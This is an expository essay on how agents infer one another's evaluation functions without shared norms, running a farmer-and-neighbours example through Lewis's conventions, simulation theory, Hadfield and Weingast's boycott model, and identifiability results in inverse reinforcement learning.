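# Inferring other agents' evaluation functions when there are no shared norms

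## What does it mean to replicate another agent's reasoning?

An agent's evaluation function is the rule by which it judges actions or outcomes. Agents that live or work near one another need some understanding of each other's evaluation functions, because one agent's actions may please or provoke the others. In most human groups, shared norms provide this understanding, since a newcomer who learns one set of rules can guess how nearly everyone will react. Without shared norms, an agent has to infer the evaluation function of each agent whose reaction matters from how that agent behaves, what it says and how it seems to reason. Philosophers and economists first studied this problem in humans. AI researchers now study it in systems that act among people and other such systems.

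A farmer has just bought land in a valley where people don't know each other well. She plans to fence a field, which will block a path that three people use. One buys her milk, another lends her a tractor at harvest, and the third walks a dog there on Sundays. Before she orders the posts, she wants to know who will object and what she will lose if they do.

To answer, she needs to know two things about each neighbour, and "evaluation function" can mean either. One is a classification, which sorts acts into acceptable and unacceptable. The other is a utility function (usually called a reward function in machine learning), which ranks outcomes as better or worse, usually by giving each a number. A neighbour's reaction depends on both. Suppose the milk buyer classifies the fence as wrong, but buying elsewhere would mean a longer drive every week. If protesting is worth 3 to him and avoiding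 the drive is worth 5, he grumbles and keeps buying. If avoiding the drive is worth 2, he leaves. The dog walker sees nothing wrong with a fence, and so has no reason to punish the farmer, however easy it would be. A farmer who knew only the classifications would expect to lose the milk buyer in both cases, and one who knew only how much he dislikes the longer drive could not tell whether he had any motive to make it. The value of his protest may also depend on what his neighbours do, since a boycott by one customer has little effect.

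Losing a customer in this way is a sanction, a penalty that one agent imposes on another for an act it judges wrong. A cold look is also a sanction. A shared norm is a rule that most members of a group follow, expect others to follow, and know that others expect them to follow. Queueing is an example, since even someone who skips the queue knows that the others expected him to wait.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives an example of how a fact becomes common knowledge. Every student in a class may know that the instructor will be late while thinking that she alone knows it. Once somebody says it aloud, each student knows that the others know, knows that they know that she knows, and so on without end.

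An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, such that no agent gains by changing only its own strategy. If everyone else drives on the right, a driver who moves to the left gains nothing and risks a collision. In a correlated equilibrium, the agents follow recommendations from a common source, such as a traffic light, and none gains by being the only one to ignore them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) calculates the benefit of a common source for two people who want to dine together but prefer different restaurants. Each gets a payoff of 2 from dining together at their own favourite, 1 from dining together at the other restaurant and 0 from eating alone. If they choose separately at random, with the probabilities that form an equilibrium, they miss each other five times in nine and each has an expected payoff of only 2/3. If they let a single coin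 toss choose the restaurant for both of them, each has an expected payoff of 3/2.

### Lewis: running the other's reasoning

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis tried to explain how conventions, especially those of language, could exist without anyone having met to agree on them. He began with coordination problems, in which agents' interests largely coincide, they can match their actions in at least two good ways, and each must choose based on what it expects the others to choose. In his first example, two people want to meet and hardly care where.

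Suppose Ann wants to go where Ben will go, so she has to predict him. Lewis proposes that she can do this by putting herself in his place. She has to know what Ben believes about the facts that determine how his options would turn out, and which outcomes he prefers. She also has to know that he has "a modicum of practical rationality", enough to choose the best option given his beliefs and preferences. From those premises she can replicate his reasoning, which means going through it herself to see which action it leads to.

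Ben's reasoning is difficult for Ann to replicate because he needs to know where she will go. She must know what he expects of her, and he may be forming that expectation by replicating her reasoning. If he is, her replication of his reasoning has to include his replication of hers, which may include a replication of his, and so on.

Lewis thinks prediction is still possible, because the reasoning can start at any depth and work outwards. He calls an ordinary expectation first-order. A second-order expectation is about someone else's first-order expectation, and so on. Suppose Ann somehow has a third-order expectation: she thinks Ben expects her to expect him at the station. She also thinks Ben takes her to be rational and keen to meet. She can therefore infer that Ben expects her to go to the station and, since he is also rational and keen to meet, that he will go. This is the first-order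 expectation she needed, so she sets off without the two having exchanged a message. Lewis insists that replication happens inside one head, where one person works out the consequences of a world that contains other people doing the same.

He also says that nobody begins with a seventeenth-order expectation and reasons down from it. In his view, people rarely have expectations above about the fourth order, and a situation that justifies a high-order expectation will normally justify the low-order ones directly. The extra orders matter because each gives a separate reason for acting, and when they all favor the same action, they support it more firmly than any one could alone. The number of possible expectations also grows quickly, since among *m* agents, one agent can have up to (*m* − 1)^*n* different expectations of order *n*. For five agents, that makes 64 at the third order.

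How accurate the prediction must be depends on the payoffs, and in one of Lewis's examples it must be very accurate. Two agents, A and B, each choose between two actions. They get 3 each if both take the first action and 1 each if both take the second. If A takes the first and B takes the second, both get −26; if A takes the second and B takes the first, both get 0. Let *p* be A's confidence that B will take the first action. For A, taking the first is then worth 3*p* − 26(1 − *p*), and taking the second is worth 1 − *p*. The first is better only when *p* is above 0.9. If A is 80 per cent sure that B will take the first action, A should still take the second, although both would be better off if they both took the first.

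Lewis's recipe takes the other agent's preferences as a premise. Ann's task is easier than the farmer's because she has to infer almost nothing about preferences, since the meeting problem specifies that both people want to meet. The farmer can replicate the milk buyer's reasoning only if she already knows how he ranks a blocked path against a longer drive. The recipe is a way to derive a prediction from an evaluation function, but it doesn't include a way to find that function.

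### Precedent as a substitute

Even in a meeting problem, Ann needs some expectation to start from. Lewis says it can come from explicit agreement, salience or precedent. An option is salient if it stands out from the rest. When the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet a friend in New York if they could not communicate beforehand, most chose Grand Central Station at noon, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Lewis treats precedent as a kind of salience, in which an option stands out because it worked last time.

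His best example comes from his hometown of Oberlin, Ohio, where for about a decade the telephone system cut off all local calls after three minutes. To reconnect, one person had to ring back while the other waited. If both rang or both waited, they couldn't get through. Residents fell into the habit of having the original caller ring back. After that, a person whose line went dead only had to remember who had dialled, and had no need to think about what the other wanted, or expected, or expected her to expect.

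Lewis notes that a single precedent can be ambiguous. Suppose Ann called Ben yesterday and, when they were cut off, called back. If Ben made the call today, "do what we did before" could mean that Ann calls back or that the original caller does. Several precedents usually resolve this, because only one description fits them all. People don't all need to know the same precedents. A motorist who has seen thousands of cars driving on the right in America can infer that an oncoming driver has seen much the same, though perhaps none of the same cars. Each act of conformity then adds a precedent, so the pattern sustains itself. Lewis first defines a convention as a regularity in a recurring coordination problem where everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform if the others do. His final definition adds that all this is common knowledge.

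A convention in this sense predicts what people will do. The farmer wants to know how people will react to what she does, and a convention predicts that only if it has become a norm. Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms. He argued that people who see someone break a convention see an act that goes against both the offender's preferences and their own, and are apt to respond with reproach or distrust. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that this shows only a tendency, since rational agents could keep up a convention without ever punishing a breach. Her objection is about what a convention is, so the practical benefit remains wherever the tendency holds. In those cases, one public pattern predicts both how people act and how they react, so there is no need to model each person separately.

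Agents can rely on precedent to avoid modelling one another only if they are already alike in what strikes them as going on in the same way. Any precedent resembles a new case in countless ways, and Lewis admits that precedents would be worthless if people did not mostly notice the same resemblances. The economist Robert Sugden raised this problem for later theories of how agents learn conventions from experience. If a partner has always chosen one action up to today, that history fits both "always this one" and "this one until today, then the other". Which pattern an agent projects depends on its own standards, so two agents with different standards can draw opposite lessons from the same history.

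### Heal: one's own mind as the model

The philosopher Jane Heal also builds on the likeness between minds. Lewis had said what premises a replication needs, while Heal asks what people generally do when they explain or predict others by their beliefs and desires. Her *Replication and Functionalism* (1986, reprinted 2003) contrasts two answers. On the functional strategy, people look at each other as they look at "stars, clouds or geological formations". The observer treats the other person as a complicated object with hidden insides, watches its behaviour and forms hypotheses about the mechanism. On the replicative strategy, the observer uses her own thinking to reproduce the other person's. Heal argues that the replicative strategy is a much more plausible account of what people do.

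Robert Gordon published a similar proposal in the same year under the name "simulation", and philosophers have generally taken the two words to refer to one process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of a chess player who wants to know her opponent's next move. She imagines herself on the other side of the board, with the opponent's beliefs and goals. She then decides what to do, using the same faculty she uses for her own decisions, and attributes that decision to her opponent, without needing a theory of how chess players think. *Simulation vs. Theory Theory* (1994) describes the simulationist as holding that the same processes drive both a person's thinking on her own behalf and her simulation of someone else.

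That is why replication takes little effort between similar minds. The predictor already has a working copy of the most complicated part and has to supply only what differs, such as the other's position on the board. The rival view, called the theory-theory, holds that prediction draws on a large body of tacit psychological information. How far people rely on each method is disputed, and so is whether the question is empirical. Alvin Goldman, another defender of simulation, treats it as a question for cognitive science, while Heal holds that a substantial role for simulation is an *a priori* truth.

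A comparison from a later passage by Heal, quoted in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, also shows where the method stops working. She likens the predictor to an engineer who tests a model aircraft in place of a real one. The engineer can rely on the model if it behaves like an aircraft of the same shape over a usefully wide range of conditions. If the real aircraft has a different shape, even exact measurements of the model can give wrong predictions about it.

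The farmer can go wrong in this way. She imagines herself as the milk buyer, with the path closed and the next dairy a long drive away, and asks what she would do. If she changes the circumstances but keeps her own evaluation function, in which people may fence their own land as they please, she will conclude that she would accept the closure and keep buying milk. Her reasoning is valid, but it predicts her own behavior instead of the buyer's. She may not notice the error, because a decision based on the wrong values can seem as sensible to her as one based on the right ones.

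The farmer can simulate the milk buyer's reasoning using his values instead of her own, just as a chess player uses her opponent's goals. But the chess player knows those goals before the game begins, because the rules define winning. The farmer has to find out what the buyer cares about, and her own mind is a poor guide to the ways he differs from her.

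## Why would an agent without shared norms have to model everyone else's evaluations?

The farmer has to find out what the milk buyer cares about because building the fence could lose her his custom. Suppose the fence is worth 8 a year to her and his custom is worth 20. The fence leaves her 8 better off if he keeps buying and 12 worse off if he stops. To decide whether to build it, she has to predict what he will do, which depends on whether he thinks closing the path is wrong and what he would give up to act on that judgment.

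If the valley had a settled rule about paths, she could ask anyone what it was. Suppose everyone there accepts that an owner may close a path if she opens another nearby. She can then predict how all three neighbours will classify the fence, and how the next family to move in will classify it once they have learned the rule. She still doesn't know how much each of them would sacrifice to punish a breach, but she doesn't need to know if she opens another path.

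Without a rule, she can infer little about the tractor owner's opinion of fences from the milk buyer's, so she needs a separate classification for each of them. If no version of the fence is acceptable to everyone, she also has to estimate how strongly each would react and choose whom to offend.

A shared rule also lets an agent generalize from one case to the whole community. *NormGym* (2026) tests newcomers in simulated communities where one hidden norm applies to everybody, so a newcomer who sees one member punished learns how the rest would judge the same act. In a valley without norms, a cold look from the tractor owner is evidence only of the tractor owner's own evaluation.

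A villager's reaction isn't very good evidence even about his own rule. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI newcomers facing a hidden community rule, points out that people often sanction by silence, avoidance or exclusion, without saying which rule someone broke. A newcomer to a village with one shared rule can compare many such incidents until only one explanation fits. But if each villager has a private rule, she has to work out each rule separately, using only that villager's reactions.

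### Agreeing on what to punish

The neighbours also need to predict one another, because whether a boycott is worth starting depends on who will join. Game theorists call this kind of problem equilibrium selection. It arises because threats of punishment can support cooperation in many different ways.

Two farmers share a ditch, and each spring each decides whether to clear her half. Clearing it lowers her own payoff by 3 but raises each farmer's payoff by 2. If both clear, each gets 1. If only one does, the shirker gets 2 and the other loses 1. If neither does, both get 0. In a single year, each does better by shirking, whatever the other does, although both do better if both clear than if neither does. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) defines a cooperation dilemma as a situation in which a player gains by departing from the strategies that give the group its highest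 total payoff while the others stick to them.

If the farmers expect to share the ditch indefinitely, they can deter shirking with threats. Suppose a payoff next year counts for 90 per cent of the same payoff today, and suppose that after any shirking both stop clearing for a set number of years. A shirker gains 1 now. She then loses 0.9 if the stoppage lasts one year, which is too little to deter her, and 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 if it lasts two, which is enough. Any longer stoppage, including a permanent one, would also deter her. The folk theorem generalises this result. As Sarkar and colleagues state it, threats to punish defectors can sustain any cooperative outcome if a game repeats indefinitely and the players are patient enough.

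The theorem does not specify which threat the farmers should use or what should trigger it. Suppose the first farmer's rule is to stop work if the ditch isn't clear by 1 April, and the second's is to stop if it is less than knee-deep. The second digs waist-deep but finishes on 10 April, so the first stops work for two years. The second has no rule about dates, so it looks to her as if her neighbour has given up clearing for no reason, and she begins a punishment of her own. Both wanted to cooperate and were willing to punish, but they had chosen different equilibria.

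People outside the quarrel can help by adding penalties to those that the farmers impose on each other. Sarkar and colleagues represent this as a sanction game attached to the original game. Each player chooses a way of classifying acts as cooperative or not and imposes a penalty on anyone whose act it classifies as uncooperative. The players then subtract these penalties from their payoffs in the original game. A penalty above 1 would make shirking on the ditch unprofitable. But the sanction game also repeats, so the folk theorem applies to it as well. It has infinitely many equilibria, and the players now have to agree on a classification.

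An institution can settle which acts deserve punishment by announcing them. Sarkar and colleagues treat such an institution as the common source of signals in a correlated equilibrium, like a traffic light, and build AI agents that try to learn which of several institutions a group obeys.

An outsider probably could not skip all this by deducing the group's classification from which rule would serve it best. Wynn and colleagues cite earlier work showing that group enforcement can stabilise almost any rule, including rules about dress and greetings that have no effect on anyone's material welfare. An agent that knew all the farmers' costs and benefits still could not work out whether they punish lateness or shallowness.

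### Two buyers and a seller

Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *What is Law?*, model how people could maintain something like law without a state to enforce it. Their agents have to coordinate a punishment although none of them can see how the others judge. Most models of collective punishment instead assume that everyone already agrees on what counts as cheating.

Two buyers, A and B, each buy a good from the same seller in every period and pay in advance. Occasionally the seller can avoid the cost of proper performance in a way the buyer would consider wrongful, and such a delivery is worth nothing to the buyer. Everyone can observe every delivery. A buyer can punish the seller only by not buying for a while.

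Each buyer has what Hadfield and Weingast call an idiosyncratic logic, a private way of classifying deliveries as wrongful or not wrongful. The classification may depend on such things as the date, the quality, the packaging, the insurance and what the parties said when contracting. Even if a delivery had only twenty yes-or-no features, there would be 2^20 possible deliveries, just over a million, and the buyer's logic classifies each one.

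Hadfield and Weingast distinguish a buyer's logic from information that the buyer can put into a report. The logic is a way of reasoning that grows out of the buyer's circumstances and changes with them. For example, a buyer with no opinion about packaging may form one after reorganising the warehouse, and a description sent to the others before then could not have included it. Hadfield and Weingast therefore assume that others cannot reproduce a buyer's logic at reasonable cost.

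Without shared norms, B doesn't know which deliveries A considers wrongful, so B can't reliably boycott the seller on A's behalf. The seller doesn't know either, so it can't avoid provoking A. A could complain after each bad delivery, but a threat deters the seller only if the seller can foresee what will trigger it.

A standard way to make people join a costly boycott is to punish those who stay out of it, then punish those who fail to punish them, and so on. Hadfield and Weingast rule this out because they think it is hard to give anyone an independent reason to follow such a strategy. The strategy also presupposes a common view of when punishment is due, which the buyers lack.

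They instead add a third party, such as a merchants' guild or village elders, that classifies deliveries but has no power to enforce anything. Its classification, which they call a common logic, is public, stable, and free for anyone to consult. It won't match either buyer's private judgment exactly. After a delivery that the common logic classifies as wrongful, A stops buying for two periods and announces the classification it is relying on. B watches the first period and decides whether to join in the second. If B joins, all three expect joint boycotts in future, and the seller stops making deliveries that would trigger them.

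### How much A has to know about B

Whether this sequence starts depends on three conditions, one for each participant. The formulas are Hadfield and Weingast's, but the figures here are only illustrative. The price *P* is 100, a good delivery is worth *V* = 150 to the buyer, and performing properly costs the seller *c* = 55. The discount factor *d* is 0.9, so a payoff next period counts for 90 per cent of the same payoff now. In each period, the seller has a probability *q* = 0.1 of getting an opportunity to make a wrongful delivery to a given buyer.

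The seller earns 45 from each proper sale. Cheating one buyer saves 55 now. If only that buyer stays away next period, the seller loses 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 and comes out 14.5 ahead. If both stay away, the loss is 81 and the seller is 26 worse off. The boycott therefore works only if both buyers join, which in general requires

*dP*/(1 + *d*) < *c* < 2*dP*/(1 + 2*d*).

With these figures, the cost of 55 lies between 47.4 and 64.3, as it should.

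Without deterrence, a buyer receives a good delivery nine times in ten and makes an average profit of 0.9 × 150 − 100 = 35 per period. Buying is therefore worthwhile, and a buyer who boycotts gives up this profit. Of the deliveries a buyer judges wrongful, let *r* be the share that are also wrongful under the common classification. If the seller avoids those, the buyer's average profit rises to 35 + 15*r*.

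B gives up 35 by boycotting for one period and then gains 15*r* in every later period. Discounted, an endless series of payments starting next period is worth nine times one payment, so B's gain is 135*r*. B joins if 135*r* is more than 35, or if *r* is above about 0.26. The general condition is

*r* ≥ ((1 − *d*)/*d*) × ((1 − *q*)/*q* − *P*/(*qV*)).

B has a reason to punish a wrong done to A because the same boycott protects B from at least about a quarter of the wrongs B cares about.

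A has to boycott for two periods, which costs 35 + 31.5 = 66.5. The gain starts only in the third period and is worth 121.5*r*. A also gets nothing for its trouble if B stays out. If *p* is the probability that A gives to B's joining, A starts only if 121.5*pr* is more than 66.5, so that *r* is above about 0.547/*p*. In general,

*r* ≥ (1/*p*) × ((1 − *d*²)/*d*²) × ((1 − *q*)/*q* − *P*/(*qV*)).

If A is certain that B will join, the common classification has to catch at least 55 per cent of what A judges wrongful. That minimum rises to 68 per cent if A thinks B will join with probability 0.8, and to 91 per cent at 0.6. Below about 0.55 it exceeds 100 per cent, so A never starts, even if the classification matches A's own judgment perfectly.

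Uncertainty about another buyer's evaluation function can be enough to prevent a boycott that would benefit both buyers. Suppose the common classification covers 90 per cent of what each buyer judges wrongful. If both joined, A would gain about 43 after the cost of the boycott and B would gain about 86. But A doesn't know the share for B. If A thinks B is equally likely to join or stay out, A's expected benefit from boycotting is about 55, against a cost of 66.5. So A keeps buying, B never sees a boycott to join, and the seller goes on using every opportunity.

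However, A doesn't need to know much. B joins if the common classification covers at least 26 per cent of B's complaints, so A only has to judge whether B's share reaches that figure. Without a common classification, A would need to know B's verdict on any delivery that might come up. In the model, a public rule therefore reduces what agents must know about each other's evaluations but doesn't eliminate it.

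The cut-offs depend heavily on the figures. With a discount factor of 0.95, A would start even if it thought B had only a 26 per cent chance of joining, provided the common classification closely matched A's own judgment. With the discount factor back at 0.9 and wrongful opportunities half as frequent, A would never start, even if it were certain that B would join, because there would be too little wrongdoing to prevent. Truth on the Market's *What is Law?*, a short summary of the paper, describes the model as an existence proof rather than an empirical prediction. That seems right, since the model does not show that doubt usually blocks cooperation.

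It also differs from Lewis's coordination problems, in which matching expectations are enough. The buyers need more, because B would rather put up with an undeterred seller than boycott based on a classification that catches one complaint in ten. A therefore cannot choose a classification just because it is well known. The classification must also suit B well enough, and only B knows whether it does.

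Once joint boycotts are established, the buyers keep drawing conclusions about each other. If the seller commits a wrong and B doesn't boycott, A infers that the common classification no longer suits B and stops boycotting for good. This gives B a reason to punish wrongs done to A, because missing one boycott would end B's own protection.

In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, a later account of the model, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) explain that each buyer must predict the classification correctly and that the prediction must also be common knowledge among the buyers and the seller. A rule with some grey areas might be clear enough for one person's planning but too vague to coordinate a boycott.

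### Whose evaluation matters

An agent does not always have to model every other agent. In the two-buyer model, neither buyer can be left out, because the boycott fails without both of them. But suppose there is a third buyer, C, and that A and B always trade with the seller. Whatever C does, a wrongful delivery still saves the seller 55, and a boycott by A and B still costs the seller 81. A can therefore propose a common classification without considering whether it covers anything that C judges wrongful.

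Hadfield and Weingast accept this consequence. They say that a common classification only has to protect the interests of those who are essential to effective enforcement. If the classification doesn't cover deliveries to C, the seller can cheat C at every opportunity without making the order that A and B enjoy any less stable.

A would also have to consider C's evaluation if the seller dealt with only two of the three buyers in each period and nobody could tell in advance which two. C's participation would then sometimes be necessary.

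The farmer can apply a similar test, in which a neighbour is relevant to her decision if any reaction he might have would change which of her options is best. Suppose the fence is worth 8 to her, and the worst the dog walker can do is stop greeting her, which she would give up 1 a year to avoid. She can build the fence without knowing whether he thinks fences are wrong, as long as she is right about what he can do. It is often easier to see what people can do to you than what they value, so this test may save her a good deal of inference.

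She may also misjudge whom she can ignore if she looks only at what each neighbour can do alone. The dog walker may be the milk buyer's brother, and he might persuade the buyer to boycott her rather than just grumble. He would then matter because he influences someone who can hurt her, so she needs to know something about who listens to whom.

In a large group where no member has much power, an agent can do well with averages instead of modelling every member's evaluations. A dairy with ten thousand customers, for example, needs to know roughly what share of them would leave over its new bottles, and a survey of a few hundred might be enough to estimate that. Individual models are necessary mainly where one member's reaction can decide the outcome, as in small groups or groups where a few members have unusual power.

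The two-buyer model does not cover boycotts that need several customers but not all of them, such as five out of twelve. No single customer is essential to such a boycott, so each may hope to leave it to the others. A customer who wants to start one then has to judge how many of the others object, and how many of those will leave the boycotting to someone else.

### Are private judgments really so private?

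Most people understand each other better than these buyers do. Traders in the same town usually know what annoys one another, and where they are alike, each can use her own reactions to predict the other's, as Heal's account of replication suggests. If A can do that, the common classification seems less necessary.

Hadfield and Weingast do expect both buyers to judge a complete failure to deliver in the same way. They attribute idiosyncratic judgments to differences in people's situations and experiences rather than to strange tastes, and they see this diversity as the source of much of the value in an economy. Suppose B makes cheese by a method that requires milk drawn the same morning. A, who bottles milk, would see nothing wrong with a delivery the next day, and nothing in A's own business would suggest that B would object.

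This reply is stronger for new or specialised activities than for ordinary ones, because agents who have dealt with the same situations for years may agree on most cases without any institution. The argument assumes that agents' logics are inaccessible to each other, but this is a simplification, and moderate doubt has the same effect. In the worked example, A refuses to start a boycott when it thinks B is as likely to join as not, and people are often that unsure about an acquaintance's view of an unfamiliar case.

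### Could a central enforcer replace the boycott?

If a state punished the seller directly, A would have no reason to care whether B would join a boycott. Hadfield and Weingast leave out the state because they want to explain order in places that had no central enforcer. In 2014 they gave medieval Iceland, gold-rush California and the merchant communities of medieval Europe as examples.

With an enforcer, the seller still needs a classification, but the enforcer's is now the one that matters, because the seller has to predict what the enforcer will punish. If the enforcer publishes its rules and follows them, the seller can consult them, as before. If the enforcer punishes whatever displeases it, the seller has to model the enforcer. This is still easier than modelling every customer, but getting it right may matter far more.

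Hadfield and Weingast (2016) argue in *Is Rule of Law an Equilibrium Without Private Ordering?* that a regime of the first sort is hard to secure by central force alone. Ordinary people will help punish breaches only if the rules are general, stable and neutral, because they won't take on that burden for rules that ignore their interests or may change tomorrow. A regime that doesn't need their help isn't under pressure to make such rules, so it won't reliably have them. Reviewing their argument in *What's "Private" about the Rule of Law?*, Austin (2016) raises the related worry that enforcement methods that bypass individuals' cooperation may weaken a government's own compliance with the rule of law.

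These replies concern the quality of a central enforcer's rules, so an enforcer with clear and stable rules could still do the job for the conduct it covers. But it can't control many of the reactions that matter to an agent, including disapproval, gossip and the decision to trade with someone else. A court can rule that the farmer is entitled to close the path, but it won't usually order the milk buyer to keep buying her milk, so she still has to work out what he thinks of the fence.

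## Why does behaviour not reveal what an agent values?

For three years the farmer has watched the milk buyer drive to her farm every Friday instead of going to the dairy further away. She hopes to infer his evaluation function from this habit and predict what he will do about the fence. But he would make the same trip whether avoiding the longer drive were worth 2 to him or 5. If protesting is worth 3 to him, he will leave if the shorter drive is worth 2 but not if it is worth 5, and she can't find out which it is by watching him make the same trip again.

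Economists have long inferred preferences from purchases, a method they call revealed preference. Machine-learning researchers call a similar task inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent has a reward function and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) started with the behaviour instead. They assumed that it earned the most reward possible and asked which reward function would make that true.

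The usual model divides the world into states, such as "at home" and "at the farm". In each state the agent picks an action, which leads to another state, sometimes partly by chance. The reward function *R* gives each step a number, and a discount factor *γ* sets how much later rewards count. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected total discounted reward. The observer sees the policy and wants to know *R*. Researchers call *R* identifiable if unlimited observations of the policy would leave only one candidate.

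### One policy, many rewards

An agent's behaviour usually isn't enough to identify its reward function. Ng and Russell found that a large set of reward functions fits an observed policy. The set always includes the function that gives zero reward to everything, because any policy is optimal for an agent with no preferences.

To get a single answer, they suggested picking the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the zero reward, but it adds no evidence. If the farmer applied this rule to the milk buyer, she would infer that he was as attached to her farm as her assumptions allowed, and conclude that he'd put up with almost any fence.

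Other members of the set are harder to spot. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, studied a change to rewards now known as potential shaping. It gives each state *s* an arbitrary number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and adds

*F*(*s*, *s*′) = *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

to the reward for each step from *s* to *s*′. They proved that this never changes which policies are optimal. Suppose *γ* is 0.9 and the potential is 0 at the buyer's home and 10 at the farm. Driving to the farm then brings him an extra 9. Driving home brings an extra −10, which counts as −9 because it comes one step later, so the round trip adds nothing. Over any longer course of events the potentials of the later states also cancel, and the total changes only by minus the potential of the starting state. The buyer can't choose where he started, so this can't affect his choices. If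 he loves arriving at the farm and hates leaving it in these proportions, he behaves exactly like someone who feels nothing about either.

Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, Ng, Harada and Russell found no other change that is safe in every environment.

### What second-best choices add

An agent that always takes its best option shows which option it ranks first, but not how it ranks the rest. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in all but the simplest environments, some reward functions have the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently. For example, if a buyer always chooses a farmer's milk, she can tell that it is his first choice, but not whether his second choice is another dairy's milk or no milk at all.

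People who sometimes take a worse option reveal more. A common model of such people is Boltzmann rationality. If *Q*(*a*) is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action *a* and choosing well from then on, it takes *a* with probability

*P*(*a*) = exp(*βQ*(*a*)) / Σ exp(*βQ*(*a*′)),

where the sum runs over all available actions and a higher *β* means fewer mistakes. Suppose the buyer went to the farm on 88 Fridays in 100 and to the other dairy on 12. The ratio is about 7.3, and its natural logarithm is 2, so *β* times his preference for the farm is 2. If *β* is 1, he prefers the farm by 2, and if *β* is 0.4, he prefers it by 5. The frequencies therefore help the farmer only if she already knows how erratic he is.

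A related model, maximum causal entropy, assumes that the agent gives up some reward for more varied behaviour. Skalse and Abate justify it by saying that people who make mistakes avoid plans that one mistake can ruin. Such a person may take a direct train even if a route with several changes is slightly faster.

Skalse and Abate show that if an agent follows one of these two noisy models, and the observer knows the model's parameters, the agent's policy determines its reward function except for potential shaping and a change they call *S*′-redistribution. The latter moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. Neither alters how the agent ranks policies in the environment where the observer watched it, so as long as that environment doesn't change, the observer can learn the ranking without recovering the exact rewards.

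### When the situation changes

The farmer does intend to change something, and an ambiguity that was harmless before the change can then mislead her.

Suppose the buyer can reach the farm by a lower road through a ford or by a road over the ridge. The ford floods one day in ten. He may hate floods, with a reward of −10 for a flooded crossing and 0 for a dry one, which averages −1 per trip. Or he may dislike the lower road's bumpy surface, with a reward of −1 on every trip. The ridge road gives him −0.5 in either case, so he takes it. Then the county builds a bridge over the ford. He now switches to the lower road if he hates floods, but stays on the ridge road if he dislikes bumps. The two reward functions differ only by *S*′-redistribution, and no amount of watching him before the bridge was built could have told them apart.

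Potential shaping survives the bridge, because the potentials cancel whatever the roads are like. It causes trouble only if the discount factor changes.

One remedy is to watch the same agent in several environments. The buyer's choice of road after the county built the bridge shows which kind of driver he is. Skalse and Abate cite a result by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) that combining information from several environments reduces the ambiguity. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes earlier work by Amin and Singh, who divide the ambiguity of rewards into two parts. The first, changes of scale and added constants, doesn't matter. The second disappears if the observer sees optimal behaviour under every possible way that actions could lead to results.

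Nobody will see the milk buyer in all those environments, but the farmer only needs to see him in the ones that resemble her plan, and by luck she may already have done so. If the council closed the path for repairs last spring, she can learn more from what he did that month than from all the Fridays before it.

### Goals or habits?

The observers in these results know how the agent turns its values into choices, apart from some random error. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. Their term "planner" means the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. A person's planner contains all of that person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. The policy is *π* = *p*(*R*), where *p* is the planner and *R* is the reward function, and the observer sees only *π*.

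Any policy is provably compatible with any reward function. The one-line proof is that, for any policy, there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward. Suppose a buyer drives to the nearest farm every Friday, which at least four explanations would fit. He may like short drives and choose well. He may like long drives and always pick the option he likes least. He may want nothing and go automatically. Or he may value each act just because his policy prescribes it.

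Some differences between these explanations matter more to the farmer than others. A buyer who minimises −*R* behaves exactly like one who maximises *R*, even in new situations, because the two minus signs cancel. Confusing the two can't make her predictions wrong, but it could lead her to do him an unwelcome favour. If she thought he liked long drives, she might offer to leave his milk at the far end of the valley. Confusing a man of habit with a man who has goals could lose her his custom, because the man of habit keeps coming after the fence goes up, while the other may weigh his grievance against the drive and leave.

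Armstrong and Mindermann are mainly concerned with an observer that wants to act on a person's behalf. It knows the person's whole policy and can already predict everything they do in the environment, but it wants their reward function so that it can help them. They argue that without assumptions about the planner, the observer can guarantee very little. They use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy the observer might follow, some reward function makes that policy at least half as bad as the worst possible one. Suppose the farmer must choose one of two gifts for the buyer, and each may be worth anything from −1 to 1 to him. Her worst mistake is to give him a gift worth −1 when the other was worth 1, a loss of 2. If she tosses a coin, her expected loss in that case is 1, and no other way of choosing has a lower worst-case expected loss.

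### Does the simplest explanation win?

Most people would reject the explanation that the man loves long drives and always thwarts himself, because it seems needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann test this intuition by measuring an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, a standard way to make Occam's razor precise.

They compare every explanation with a plain description of the policy. Any planner and reward function that fit will yield the policy with one short extra instruction ("apply the planner to the reward"), so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. The story of the man without goals is just the policy plus an instruction to ignore rewards, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. The story of the man who values each act because his policy prescribes it is about as simple too. Changing *R* to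 −*R* and the maximiser to a minimiser adds only two minus signs to an explanation.

They argue that a realistic account of a person takes many more lines because it has to say exactly how he falls short of rationality. They mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods. A full account would have to state how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. If they are right, an observer who prefers simpler accounts would conclude that people have no goals at all.

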